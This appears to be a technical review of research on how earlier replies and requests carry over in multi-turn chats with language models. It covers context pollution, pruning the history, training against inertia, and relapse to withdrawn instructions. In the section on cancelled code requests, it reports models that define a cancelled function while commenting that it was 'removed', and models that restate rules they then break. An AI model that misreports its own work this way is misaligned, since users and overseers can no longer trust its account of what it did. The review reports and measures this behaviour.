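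They first examined attention. As rounds accumulated, the models gave more weight to their own earlier replies and less to the system prompt, while the weight on the incoming descriptions stayed about the same. Tokens in a new reply also gave disproportionate weight to tokens near the same position in earlier replies. This pattern forms a diagonal line on a chart with the new reply along one axis and an earlier reply along the other.

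Wan and colleagues measured this by adding up the attention that fell within five tokens of the matching position. In Qwen3-8B, it came to about 2% of all attention, compared with 9% for earlier replies as a whole. Those figures are hard to interpret on their own because a band eleven tokens wide covers a good part of a short reply and would catch some attention anyway. The task also required every reply to contain a thought and then an action, so some of the alignment may reflect that layout.

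A maze test gives better evidence that earlier moves affect later ones. The agent always started from the same position with the same goal, but its history contained one of two sets of four moves. The first, "left, left, up, up", led straight to the current position, while the second, "right, left, right, left", went back and forth. Over 64 attempts of up to 60 steps each, agents with the second history did far worse. The agent scored just 3.1 when the software supplied only the latest six rounds, even though the four back-and-forth moves soon dropped out of the input. By then it had presumably made similar moves of its own, which kept the pattern going. The score was 32.8 when the software periodically cleared nearly everything from the input.

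Wan and colleagues then trained the model to show less inertia. At many points in a task, they had it choose an action twice in the same state, once with as much history as possible and once with only the last six rounds. They discarded cases where the two choices matched and trained the model to prefer the short-history action, on the assumption that it contained less inertia, so nobody had to judge which action was better. During data collection the model carried out the long-history action, so it often ended up in poor situations it needed to learn to escape. Training used 8,000 of these pairs and adjusted 0.4% of the model's parameters.

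These are the average scores across the eight tasks, before and after training:

| History supplied to the agent | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Periodically cleared | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

Both models did about ten points better with six rounds than with the full history, despite having less information. Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B but made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which Wan and colleagues attribute to Llama's weaker initial inertia. In a crafting game, for example, Llama repeated its last action 6% of the time and Qwen 28%. Qwen's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged its other abilities.

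Comparing long and short histories doesn't isolate imitation, because a longer history contains more of everything, including old descriptions that could distract the model. The maze test largely avoids this problem, since both of its histories contain four moves. Training also reduced diagonal attention by more than 10%, a larger drop than in attention to earlier replies generally. This suggests that diagonal attention is related to the repetition, but the researchers say explicitly that they don't claim it is the cause. Experiments by Yang and colleagues give another reason for caution, because blocking attention to part of the prompt revealed what controlled the answer, while the raw attention weights did not.

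### Self-commitment in survey answers

An earlier reply can also push the next one in the opposite direction. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another about the same thing, which he calls self-commitment. A typical pair is "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn as the first answer and measured how the second changed. The study used 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 subjects and 22 open models with 0.5 billion to about 73 billion parameters.

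He measured the effect, which he calls coupling, as a difference in log odds:

coupling = log odds of a second "Yes" after "Yes" − log odds of a second "Yes" after "No"

A coupling of zero means that the first answer had no effect on the second. A positive value means that the first answer made the same word more likely in the second, and a negative value means that it made the other word more likely. Coupling describes a multiplication of the odds, like the doubling in the illustration, but it is measured. The two conversations differed in only one token, so that token must have caused any change.

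Switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in fewer than half of the pairs, so plain repetition is a poor description of what most of these models did. In the three base models, which had no such training, a first "Yes" made a second more likely in most pairs. It sometimes makes sense for a first "Yes" to make a second less likely, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable.

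Armstrong also looked for where models store the first answer. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which its layers update in turn. He compared these numbers after "Yes" and after "No" and averaged the difference over many questions. This average difference is a direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to the numbers. When he removed it across a range of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% in the instruction-trained models.

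Removing the direction did little harm to most models' ability to predict ordinary text when the first token was left unchanged. But it changed 40% of answers to single questions in Qwen3-1.7B and 34% in Qwen3-4B. The direction evidently carries some of the model's general tendency to say yes, as well as information about its last answer.

The system prompt could reverse the effect. In the main experiment, Armstrong told models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. Under that prompt, 12% of pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had positive coupling, compared with 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. Armstrong concludes that the model stores its answer in much the same way under both prompts but uses it differently. Five other models that he tested with both prompts changed much less. Still, a developer who measures imitation under one system prompt shouldn't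 assume that the result holds under another.

### Testing the explanation on formatting

None of these experiments measured whether a requested format carries over. Wan and colleagues studied agents' actions, Armstrong studied one-word survey answers that he had inserted himself, and Sinha and colleagues studied sums. Nearly all the models were open and far less capable than the leading chatbots of late 2026, and many were small. Together the results make it plausible that a bulleted reply encourages more bullets, but they don't show how often this happens or by what mechanism.

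A researcher with access to a model's internals could adapt the same methods. They would first isolate the earlier reply's influence by deleting the request and presenting the laptop comparison in either bullets or prose. If the bulleted version leads to more lists in the reply about the father, they could block attention from the new reply to the old line breaks, hyphens and bold markers, and separately to an equal number of ordinary words. If only blocking the layout marks removes the extra bullets, the model is drawing on the marks themselves. The researcher could then disable induction heads, function-vector heads and random heads in turn to find out which kind matters.

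Using Armstrong's method, a researcher could average the difference in the model's internal states between bulleted and prose replies on many subjects, remove that direction, and see whether carryover stops on subjects left out of the average. The researcher would also need to check that the model can still write a list when a user asks for one. If it can't, the researcher has removed its ability to use bullets rather than the influence of earlier ones.

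Tone and language may carry over differently from formatting such as bullets. A pirate's explanation of tides and a pirate's advice on a tax form share few exact phrases, and those phrases needn't fall at the same positions, so neither exact copying nor diagonal attention seems likely to explain a lasting pirate voice. Similarly, a new French sentence needs words that weren't in the last one. If disabling the exact-copying heads stopped bullets from carrying over but left the French and the pirate voice intact, these forms would depend at least partly on different mechanisms. If a form persists when no earlier reply contains it, as can happen with a withdrawn request, imitation of earlier replies can't be the cause.

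## What happens when earlier replies are removed, summarised or trained against

If a model copies the form of its earlier replies, removing those replies from the conversation history should reduce the carry-over. Several research groups have edited histories this way, and others have trained models to rely less on their earlier replies. Nearly all measured the quality or correctness of the next reply rather than its format, but their results still show how much a chatbot depends on its earlier replies and what goes wrong without them.

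### Real chats with less history

Huang and colleagues sampled 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models wrote new replies to every user message after the first. Three were open models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model worked from five versions of the history:

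- the full history
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder in place of each reply
- only the last exchange before the new message
- all the user's messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary by the same model
- nothing except the new message

GPT-5 compared each reply with the one written from the full history and judged which was better, or whether they tied, on quality and on staying on topic. One researcher also judged 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history.

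| History | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Replies summarised | 3 | 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| Replies omitted | 1 | 2 |
| Everything deleted | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a generous standard here, because a model could do clearly worse and still meet it, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than ten percentage points apart.

The earlier replies in this experiment came from the chat logs and were written by other models. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, omitting them looked better than it had with the logged replies, and the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them. Self-imitation could explain this, but these two smaller models' replies may also have been worse to build on than the logged ones, which came from stronger systems such as GPT-4.

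Little was lost partly because many messages don't depend on the earlier conversation. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the user messages after the first as new, self-contained requests, a group that would include the message about the father's death. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on something earlier, such as "Can the opening be a bit more inviting?", and 33.1% referred back without specific feedback, as "and the tablet?" does. For self-contained requests, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without the old replies. For both kinds of follow-up, they more often did better with the full history.

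A message that makes sense on its own can still be covered by an earlier instruction meant to apply throughout the conversation. Removing only the assistant's replies keeps that instruction, but deleting the whole history removes it too and makes the chatbot more likely to return to its default behaviour.

Summaries also shortened the new replies by roughly 25% at the median. In one chat about training neural networks, the user asked a third question that built on the second. With the full history, the model wrote 11,153 characters and mostly answered the second question again, whereas with summaries it addressed the third in 3,754 characters. Huang and colleagues concluded that keeping full replies in the history leads models to repeat old material.

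Another possible explanation, more directly relevant to carryover, is in-context imitation. The summaries appeared in the assistant's own turns, so every earlier reply in the history was one sentence long. Imitating that pattern would make the next reply shorter even if rehashing played no part. A researcher could separate the two explanations by moving the same summaries into a system message, where they would no longer look like examples of the assistant's replies.

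### Context pollution in GPT-5.2

Huang and colleagues also estimated how often earlier replies do damage. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 WildChat conversations with the full history. It flagged context pollution in 104 of the replies, or 14.3%, and in 59 of the conversations, or 39.3%. The published categories add up to 103:

| What came from an earlier reply | Replies |
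|---|---|
| A storyline, assumption or task structure that overrode the user's new instruction | 39 |
| Incorrect code, or syntax from the wrong programming language | 30 |
| A false fact | 27 |
| Verbose reasoning or stylistic habits | 6 |
| A misused formula | 1 |

Most of the flagged cases concern content or code, and many of the 729 replies come from chats where the user may never have asked for a particular form, so 14.3% is not the rate at which one-off requests carry over. Only the six cases in the fourth row, 0.8% of the replies, are defined partly by style, though some of the 39 in the first row may also involve style.

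The count could also miss carryover. Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to flag only what was clearly harmful or incorrect, so it might well have passed a reply that gave a grieving user six sensible bullet points. Its average confidence in the three largest categories was only about 0.75, and the researchers checked only a subset of its labels by hand. The true rate for requests about form could therefore be higher or lower than any figure in the table. Measuring that rate would require chats in which the user had made such a request, later messages outside the request's scope, and a chance rate for comparison.

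The best-known example of style spreading comes from Qwen3-4B. A user asked how to call a function inside another function in Python and got a tutorial of about 500 words with code blocks. The user then wrote "Reflect on your response", and the model produced a second tutorial in the same style. When a placeholder replaced the first tutorial, the model wrote something closer to a reflection, and the judge's quality score rose from 3 to 7 out of 10.

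The higher score is a little odd, because the model no longer had the text it was supposed to reflect on and could only guess at it from the user's original question. The example illustrates the reply route, but it isn't carryover from a one-off request, since the user had asked a question and never requested a tutorial.

Another Qwen3-4B chat, about software for storing recipes, is a purer example of form carrying over. While reasoning about its first reply, the model listed some 30 features in lines beginning with "Also". When the user later asked about reviews and scores, its reasoning contained more than 50 such lines. Without the earlier text, the model reasoned in ordinary paragraphs and gave a shorter, better organised answer.

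### What the filler test proves

Long inputs can make models perform worse, so Huang and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the pollution. For the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories, they replaced every earlier assistant reply with unrelated text of the same length, using random Python for the code cases and random Wikipedia passages for the others. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the same labeller found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies.

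This result was close to guaranteed, because pollution by definition comes from an earlier reply. If a false claim about a novel is replaced with a passage about a river, the next reply has no claim to repeat. The test does show that a long history of irrelevant text doesn't lead the labeller to report pollution. It can't show whether the original errors spread because the model gave extra weight to its own replies, because the text was relevant to the question, or because any plausible claim in that position would have had the same effect.

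Huang and colleagues also report no second attempt with the original history for comparison, and some of the 96 problems would probably have gone away by chance. They didn't rerun the 625 unflagged replies either, some of which might have been worse with the filler.

To study formatting, a better filler would keep the earlier reply's layout and replace only its content. A researcher could replace the laptop comparison with a bulleted text about rivers in one version and the same text in prose in another. If the reply about the father contained more bullets after the bulleted version, layout alone would be carrying over.

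Another way to improve the test is to measure something that doesn't depend on earlier replies by definition, such as whether the final answer is right. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses suitable tasks, which a model can solve from one complete message but which are revealed piece by piece over several messages. Models do much worse when the tasks are split up this way, partly because they guess at missing details and then rely on the guesses. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the user says that John has an 80-foot tree to cut into planks. Qwen3-4B assumes that the trunk is a cylinder ten inches wide and starts calculating volumes. Four messages later it concludes that John earns $97.80, but the correct answer is $96.

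Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 such conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. The single word raised scores by 0.069 and the repeated word by 0.068, so the gain didn't come from shortening the history.

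The average change was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, replacing the old replies fixed 303 of the 595 original failures (50.9%) and spoiled 195 of the 1,329 original successes (14.7%). Calls to outside tools improved a lot, while programming got worse, perhaps because a final program often builds on an earlier draft. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, did much worse overall. Some of these changes are noise, since repeat runs of the same edit didn't always give the same result, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

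Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, but most replacements changed nothing. It made almost no difference how far back the reply was. A developer who deletes only the latest or only the oldest reply would therefore often miss the one that matters, at least on tasks like these.

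### Keeping old replies only when they are needed

Since some messages need the old replies and others don't, a system could decide each time. Huang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to do this for GPT-5.2. From the new message, the history and a few figures such as the length of the chat, it estimates P, the probability that the judge would prefer a reply written with the full history. Ties count against keeping the history, because a tie means the extra text brought no benefit. The filter then subtracts a penalty for length:

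score = P − λ × (length of the old replies ÷ average length)

It keeps all the old replies if the score reaches a threshold τ and omits all of them otherwise. The developer chooses λ and τ to suit the budget.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.4. If P is 0.7 for "and the tablet?" and the history is of average length, the score is 0.6 and the filter keeps the comparison. If P is 0.35 for the message about the father, the score is 0.25 and the filter removes the comparison. But if the chat had been four times as long as average, the tablet question would score only 0.3, and the filter would remove the comparison purely to save money, even though the question depends on it.

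At one setting, the filter kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of the tokens. In a further test across all four models, replies generated with the filter were at least as good as those from the full history in 87.5% to 92.7% of cases, with savings of 38% to 49%. However, the classifier is weak, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.61. The filter probably works this well because so many messages get a good answer either way.

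The filter's main limitation for carryover is that it removes only the assistant's replies. When it drops the bulleted comparison, the words "in bullet points" remain in the user's first message, so the request can still influence later replies. The filter also selects replies without regard to their form. If a question needs a price from an old reply, the filter might keep the old replies, bullets included.

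*How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* (Kim and Koch, 2026) reports an experiment in which a system drops replies that the user still needs. In its artificial travel bookings, the assistant offers a shuttle, the user accepts it by number, and more offers follow. The system kept every user message plus the last three messages of any kind. It therefore kept the acceptance but dropped the offer, which left no way to tell what the user had accepted. Qwen2.5-14B did better under this policy when users stated their wishes directly, but worse when the answer depended on an earlier offer. The other model, Mistral-7B, scored close to zero throughout.

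A one-sentence summary can fail in the same way. "The assistant compared two laptops on price, weight and battery life" leaves out the laptops' prices, so the model can't rank the tablet against them. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) keeps the beginning and end of each reply and cuts the middle. This gave a better balance than keeping whole replies or none when the task was to spot contradictions between a user's own requirements. It would do less to prevent carryover, because the first few lines of a bulleted reply are enough to show the format.

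*DimMem* (2026) describes a memory system that looks up old replies only when a question seems to need them. It looked them up for 12.2% of questions, which raised accuracy on questions about earlier replies by 48.2 points and used about a third as many tokens as looking them up every time. Its detector missed only one question that needed an old reply. However, those test questions ask about something the assistant wrote earlier, so the result may not hold for follow-ups such as "and the tablet?", which depend on an earlier reply without mentioning it.

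None of these systems separates a reply's content from its formatting. To reduce carryover, a developer could store the laptop comparison as plain facts, without bullets or bold type, and supply them when a question needs them. The model would then have the prices but no list to copy. The drawback is that the model might answer a follow-up about the tablet in prose, unless it also applied the original request correctly.

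### Reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors

A developer can also train the model to be less swayed by the conversation history instead of editing it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that models stick to their earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it, which they call contextual inertia. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally so in conversations that ended in right and wrong answers, so the models weren't selectively reusing good work. GPT-4o also traced more than 70% of the wrong answers to earlier replies. The models could usually solve these problems from a single message, and the share would be lower for problems that are hard in any format.

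Their remedy compares the model with itself. A "single-turn anchor" is the way the model would answer if the user had put everything in one message. Training has four steps:

1. Collect conversations in which the model does better with one complete message than with the same information spread over several.
2. Have the model write a group of final replies to each conversation, with the old replies still in the history.
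3. Give each final reply a reward for being correct, plus a smaller one for resembling what the original model would write after the single message.
4. Adjust the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely.

The reward is R = V + αA. V is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. A is the anchor reward:

A = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the original model gives to each token of the reply when it is shown the single message. Raising the product to the power 1/n keeps long replies from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, A is about 0.65. Chen and colleagues set α to one divided by the number of replies in the group. With eight replies, the anchor adds at most 0.125, so a wrong reply can never get a higher reward than a correct one.

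The researchers trained four small open models on maths conversations alone. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 85.7% when the user added facts one at a time, and from 66.9% to 82.2% when the user corrected mistakes in the original question. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general. With only the reward for correctness, the same model reached 80.3% with added facts and 83.6% with corrections, so the anchor raised accuracy in the first case and slightly lowered it in the second. In the other three models, the anchor improved every score they reported for this comparison.

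Training also made the inertia more selective. Final answers still resembled the previous reply when the history was good, but less so when it was bad. Users would want roughly the same for format, with bullets continuing in a reply about the tablet but not in one about the bereavement.

### Training against a cleaned history

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer more as it would if it had never seen its earlier replies. The training corrects intermediate replies as well as the final answer. The model being trained, called the student, takes part in an ordinary conversation that includes all its earlier replies. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the user's messages so far but none of the earlier replies. For each token the student has written, the copy calculates the probability it would have given each possible token at that point. Training then moves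 the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

For the final answer, the copy also gets the complete task in one block. About a fifth of the training steps use ordinary single-message tasks, to keep the student from getting worse at them. The method gives replies in the middle of a conversation less weight when the student and the copy disagree strongly. If δ is the size of the disagreement and m is the median disagreement so far in the conversation, the weight is m ÷ (m + δ). A reply with the median disagreement gets a weight of one half, and one with four times the median gets one fifth.

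Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1% on tasks revealed piece by piece, and slipped from 79.3% to 78.6% on complete tasks. Without the training on replies in the middle of conversations, accuracy on the tasks revealed piece by piece would have risen only to 61.6%. In the same comparison, single-turn anchors reached 57.6%. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a similar gain by correcting only the final answer, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths revealed in pieces from 65.9% to 82.5%.

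Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting the old replies. This raised the untrained model's accuracy on tool calls from 16.8% to 54.5%, compared with 46.8% for the trained model with its replies left in place. The scoring differed slightly, but deletion was clearly competitive with training.

This is because the user's messages in these tasks contain everything the model needs. None of them depends on an earlier reply, as "use the second one" or "make that shorter" would. The tasks therefore don't reveal the training's likely drawback, which is that a copy that can't see the old replies is a poor guide to answering a question like "and the tablet?" The weighting should limit the harm, since the student and the copy would disagree strongly on such questions, but the published tests don't check this. Single-turn anchors have the same problem. Chen and colleagues merge the user's messages into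 one, and a message that accepts an earlier offer makes no sense without the offer.

### Why these methods may not stop carryover

All three training methods treat everything the user has said as still in force unless the user corrects it. That is right for the facts of a maths problem but wrong for one-off requests. For example, merging the laptop user's messages would produce a single message requesting both a comparison in bullet points and advice about a bereavement. A model trained to match its answer to that message might learn to use bullets for both.

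The cleaned history in *MAIGO* could even strengthen the request route. In the original chat, the bulleted comparison shows that the assistant has already done what the user asked. When the comparison is removed, the user's message about the father comes directly after the request for bullet points, which can then look unanswered. Huang and colleagues guarded against this in their own test with a system message explaining that the assistant had already answered the earlier turns.

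A version aimed at format would have to clean the history differently. The copy could be given the laptop comparison rewritten as prose, with the same prices and weights, and the user's request without the words "in bullet points". Training the student towards the copy's reply about the father would discourage the bullets without teaching the student to ignore its earlier answer. The developer would apply this only to messages the request didn't cover, or the student would also learn to drop the bullets for the tablet. A person or another model would therefore have to judge the scope of every request in the training data.

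### Starting a new chat

A user can't retrain the model but can always open a new chat. For the message about the father, this completely removes carryover within the chat and loses nothing, because the message doesn't depend on the laptop comparison. Roughly a third of the messages that Huang and colleagues studied were self-contained in this way. For the rest, opening a new chat without explaining the context is like the condition in which they deleted the whole history, the only one in which every model did worse than with the full history.

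*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends starting a new chat when a conversation has gone wrong, because repeating the same information there may work better than continuing the old one. To save retyping, the user can first ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into the new chat.

One WildChat user had much the same idea. Their program was supposed to keep a population of ten individuals, but successive attempts to fix it produced two, then eight, then two again. The user finally asked for a text, including the code, to paste into a new conversation. This would have omitted the history of failed repairs but still included the faulty code.

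A summary can carry over formatting too. A summary of everything the user has said may well include "the user wants bullet points", which makes a request about laptops look like a standing instruction. The summary may also be a bulleted list itself, which the user can avoid by asking for plain prose. Before pasting the summary, the user should delete requests that have served their purpose, keep any that began with "from now on", and copy over the facts they still need from old replies, such as the laptops' prices.

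Starting a new chat is also a rough way to test where the bullets came from. If the user sends the message about their father in a new chat and gets a list again, the old conversation probably wasn't the main cause. The model could be using lists by default, or following preferences saved in the user's settings, which a new chat doesn't clear.

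## Requests that keep acting after the user withdraws them

A user who doesn't want to start a new chat can tell the model that an old request no longer applies. Withdrawals also give researchers their clearest test, because they remove doubt about what the user wants. A user who once asked for bullet points might still want them in a reply about a bereavement, but not after writing "please, no more bullet points". If the model then returns to bullets, that counts as relapse.

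### Cancelled requests in code

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, measured relapse with short programming tasks because a program can check the results. Each of the 67 tasks in the RELAPSE-Code benchmark starts with a request for a Python function. The user then asks for several extra helper functions with specific names, such as "audit_log" or "sanitize_args", and says they can be empty. Later the user cancels the second of these requests by name and asks the model to keep the code lean. The other requests stay in force. The model has relapsed if it defines the cancelled function anyway. An empty function does nothing, so a model would rarely add one with that exact name by chance.

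In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relapse rose steeply with the number of helper functions the user had asked for:

| Helper functions requested | Cancelled straight away | Cancelled after unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 attempts each, so their true rates are probably below about 0.5%.

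The test conversations contain only the user's messages. The model reads them all at once and writes a single reply, so it has no earlier reply to copy. All of this relapse therefore came from the user's requests. Zhu names copying by induction heads as a possible mechanism, but here they could only have copied the function's name from the user's messages.

Relapse may increase with load mostly because the model is bad at leaving one item out of a long list, rather than because any one request persists more strongly. A user who asks for eight functions and cancels one still wants seven empty functions, and the eighth would fit in with them. A chat with a single request for bullets is closer to the top row of the table, where relapse was about 1%, although a real chat would also contain bulleted replies.

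Relapse was more common when unrelated messages came before the cancellation. The relapse rate was 23.3% directly after the cancellation, and as many as eight further messages made no detectable difference. The rate might not stay flat in an ordinary chat, where every relapse would add another example to the history.

Some of the model's replies defined a function and then described it as removed. In one, a comment beside the cancelled function stated that it had been removed "as per the latest instruction". So a chatbot's assurance that it has stopped using bullets is weak evidence that it has.

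### Reminders and compiled lists

Zhu also compared several things a developer's software could add to these conversations. All but the last version kept the user's own cancellation, so the notes about the cancelled function repeat what the model has already read.

| What the software adds | Relapse |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% |
| An irrelevant note about document numbering | 14.0% |
| A note that the user has revoked the request | 8.7% |
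| A note that the function is no longer needed and the code should stay lean | 4.7% |
| A list of the requests in force, in place of the conversation | 0% |

The irrelevant note made no detectable difference, so the revocation note probably helped because of its content, not because it made the prompt longer. The evidence that it helped is fairly thin, though. It clearly outperformed the irrelevant note, but one of the two statistical tests comparing it with no note gave a borderline result.

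Zhu calls the next note a "positive replacement" because it describes the code the user wants now. But it also prohibits defining any helper functions except those the user still requires. This is broader than the original cancellation, so the added strictness may explain the better result as much as the positive wording does.

With the compiled list, the model never relapsed in 378 usable replies. The software tracks which requests are still in force and sends the model only those, as one numbered list. The cancelled function's name no longer appears anywhere, so the model would have to invent it to relapse. The list therefore removes the need to handle a cancellation and doesn't teach the model to do so.

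However, with the list, the average score on the remaining requirements fell by 3.4 points, and 6.0% of replies contained code that Python couldn't read, compared with 0.2% when the software added nothing. Each finished task also used about 1.5 times as many tokens. Even if every broken reply counted as a relapse, relapse would still be lower with the list. The notes had little downside, lowering the score by at most 1.3 points.

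A developer can also check each reply and have the model try again. In a separate comparison by Zhu with equal budgets, 25.0% of the final replies contained relapse when the checker had no information about cancellations. The figure was 2.5% when the checker had that information, and again zero with the compiled list. Most of the gain therefore came from detecting the relapse. Checking could work for bullets, which a program can easily detect, but a lingering pirate tone would be harder to check.

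### Persistence and relapse for formatting rules

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studies conversations closer to ordinary chat. Its rules govern the form of a reply, such as using exactly five bullets, writing in capitals, staying under 80 words or ending with a set phrase. Over four to eight turns, a scripted user adds, changes and withdraws these rules, with at most three in force at a time. In half the conversations, the user also asks an unrelated question before returning to the task. The model's earlier replies stay in the history, so it can relapse by either route.

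After each turn, a program calculates two figures:

persistence = rules in force that the reply obeys ÷ all rules in force

relapse = withdrawn rules that the reply still obeys ÷ all withdrawn rules that count

Suppose the user wants fewer than 80 words and a closing phrase, and has withdrawn earlier requests for five bullets and capital letters. The model writes 60 words in five bullets, in lower case, without the closing phrase. It has followed one of the two current requests and one of the two withdrawn ones, so persistence and relapse are both 50%.

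A reply can follow a withdrawn rule by chance, so only some types of rule can be used to test whether withdrawn rules persist. Varshney and Yadav measured how often the model's replies complied with each type when it had been given no rules, and excluded types with a rate above 10%. They dropped bans on particular words such as "very", since about 95% of ordinary replies already complied. They kept the rule requiring an exact number of bullets, which had a chance rate of 2%. The laptop user's "in bullet points" names no number, so a model that often uses lists would comply by chance much more often, and this test might have had to exclude the request.

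They also don't count it as a relapse when a reply follows an old rule that the new one implies. For example, if the user changes the limit from 80 words to 50, a 40-word reply obeys both limits.

### How obedience training made withdrawn rules stick

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and 300 conversations, which included six types of rule that the model never met in training. Training the model to follow rules made it follow withdrawn ones more often too:

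| Version of the model | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Trained to obey rules in single messages | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| Trained to track and obey rules across a conversation | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| The same, with preference training added | 83.4% | 9.4% |

This is the earlier trade-off between reversion and carryover, now measured with withdrawn rules.

The third version shows that the trade-off doesn't come only from careless training data. During its training, the model wrote a list of rules before each reply, marking which were in force and which the user had withdrawn. The researchers kept a turn only if the list was exactly right and the reply obeyed every rule in force and contained no detectable relapse. Relapse still nearly doubled. Varshney and Yadav argue that discarding bad replies keeps the model from learning to imitate them but doesn't make them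 less likely, as a penalty would.

Relapse doesn't always rise with persistence. Qwen2.5-7B started with a higher relapse rate, 23.0%, and the same training raised its persistence from 73.1% to 83.0% while relapse fell slightly, to 22.0%.

### Tracking a rule and acting on it

After this training, Llama's list of rules was exactly right on 92% of turns when the types of rule were familiar. In those conversations, it still obeyed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules that counted. It could list a rule as withdrawn and then follow it in the next paragraph. With unfamiliar types of rule, the list was exactly right on only 51% of turns, so poor tracking may explain some of the cases where Llama followed withdrawn rules there.

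*Models Recall What They Violate* (Kruthof, 2026) found a similar gap for rules still in force. Models developed research ideas under fixed restrictions and occasionally had to restate them. The share of runs in which a model restated a restriction correctly but broke it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures depend on which model did the judging, since a different judge gave every model a higher rate. Size alone doesn't close the gap, because the Llama model did very badly despite having 70 billion parameters.

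Simply asking a model to keep track of instructions doesn't help either. When Varshney and Yadav told the original Llama to write its own list of rules before answering, the list was right on only 0.3% of turns. The model left out rules, confused similar ones and mistook details of the task for rules. Persistence fell by about 21 points and relapse rose by 5. A user who adds "keep track of which instructions still apply" to a small model's prompt may therefore make things worse.

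### Preference training against relapse

Varshney and Yadav used preference training to penalise relapse directly. This method takes two replies to the same conversation, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. The model generated all the replies, and a program labelled them. The better reply always passed every check. The worse reply obeyed a withdrawn rule in about 70% of the pairs and broke a rule still in force in the rest. A short run on 931 pairs cut relapse from 24.6% to 9.4%.

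The effect of training depended heavily on the choice of pairs. When the researchers swapped the labels on half of them, relapse stayed at 24.2%, so extra training alone didn't help. Training on pairs about breaking rules still in force raised relapse to 28.4%, the same coupling as before. Training only on pairs about relapse lowered it to 14.2%, and the mixture did best. The model's list of rules was no more accurate after training, which suggests that it had learned to act on what it was already tracking.

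Much of the drop in relapse from 24.6% to 9.4% came from repairing damage done by the earlier training. The final rate was only 3.6 points lower than the original Llama's. When the researchers repeated the whole process with a different random seed, relapse fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B improved more clearly, from 23.0% to 14.4%. The share of error-free conversations also rose in both models, from 29.0% to 37.0% in the first Llama run.

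The training also made Llama worse at other things. Its score fell by 6.5 points on IFEval, which tests instructions in single messages, and by the same amount on the third turn of a benchmark that only adds instructions. Varshney and Yadav tried to recover some of this by blending the original and trained models:

blended weights = original weights + α × (trained weights − original weights)

With α at one half, the IFEval score came within two points of the original, but relapse went back up to 15.2%. With α at three quarters, relapse was 12.5% and IFEval was still about four points below the original. Neither blend kept both the low relapse and the general ability. Mixing ordinary instructions into the training data might work better, but the study didn't test this.

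### Does naming a withdrawn rule bring it back?

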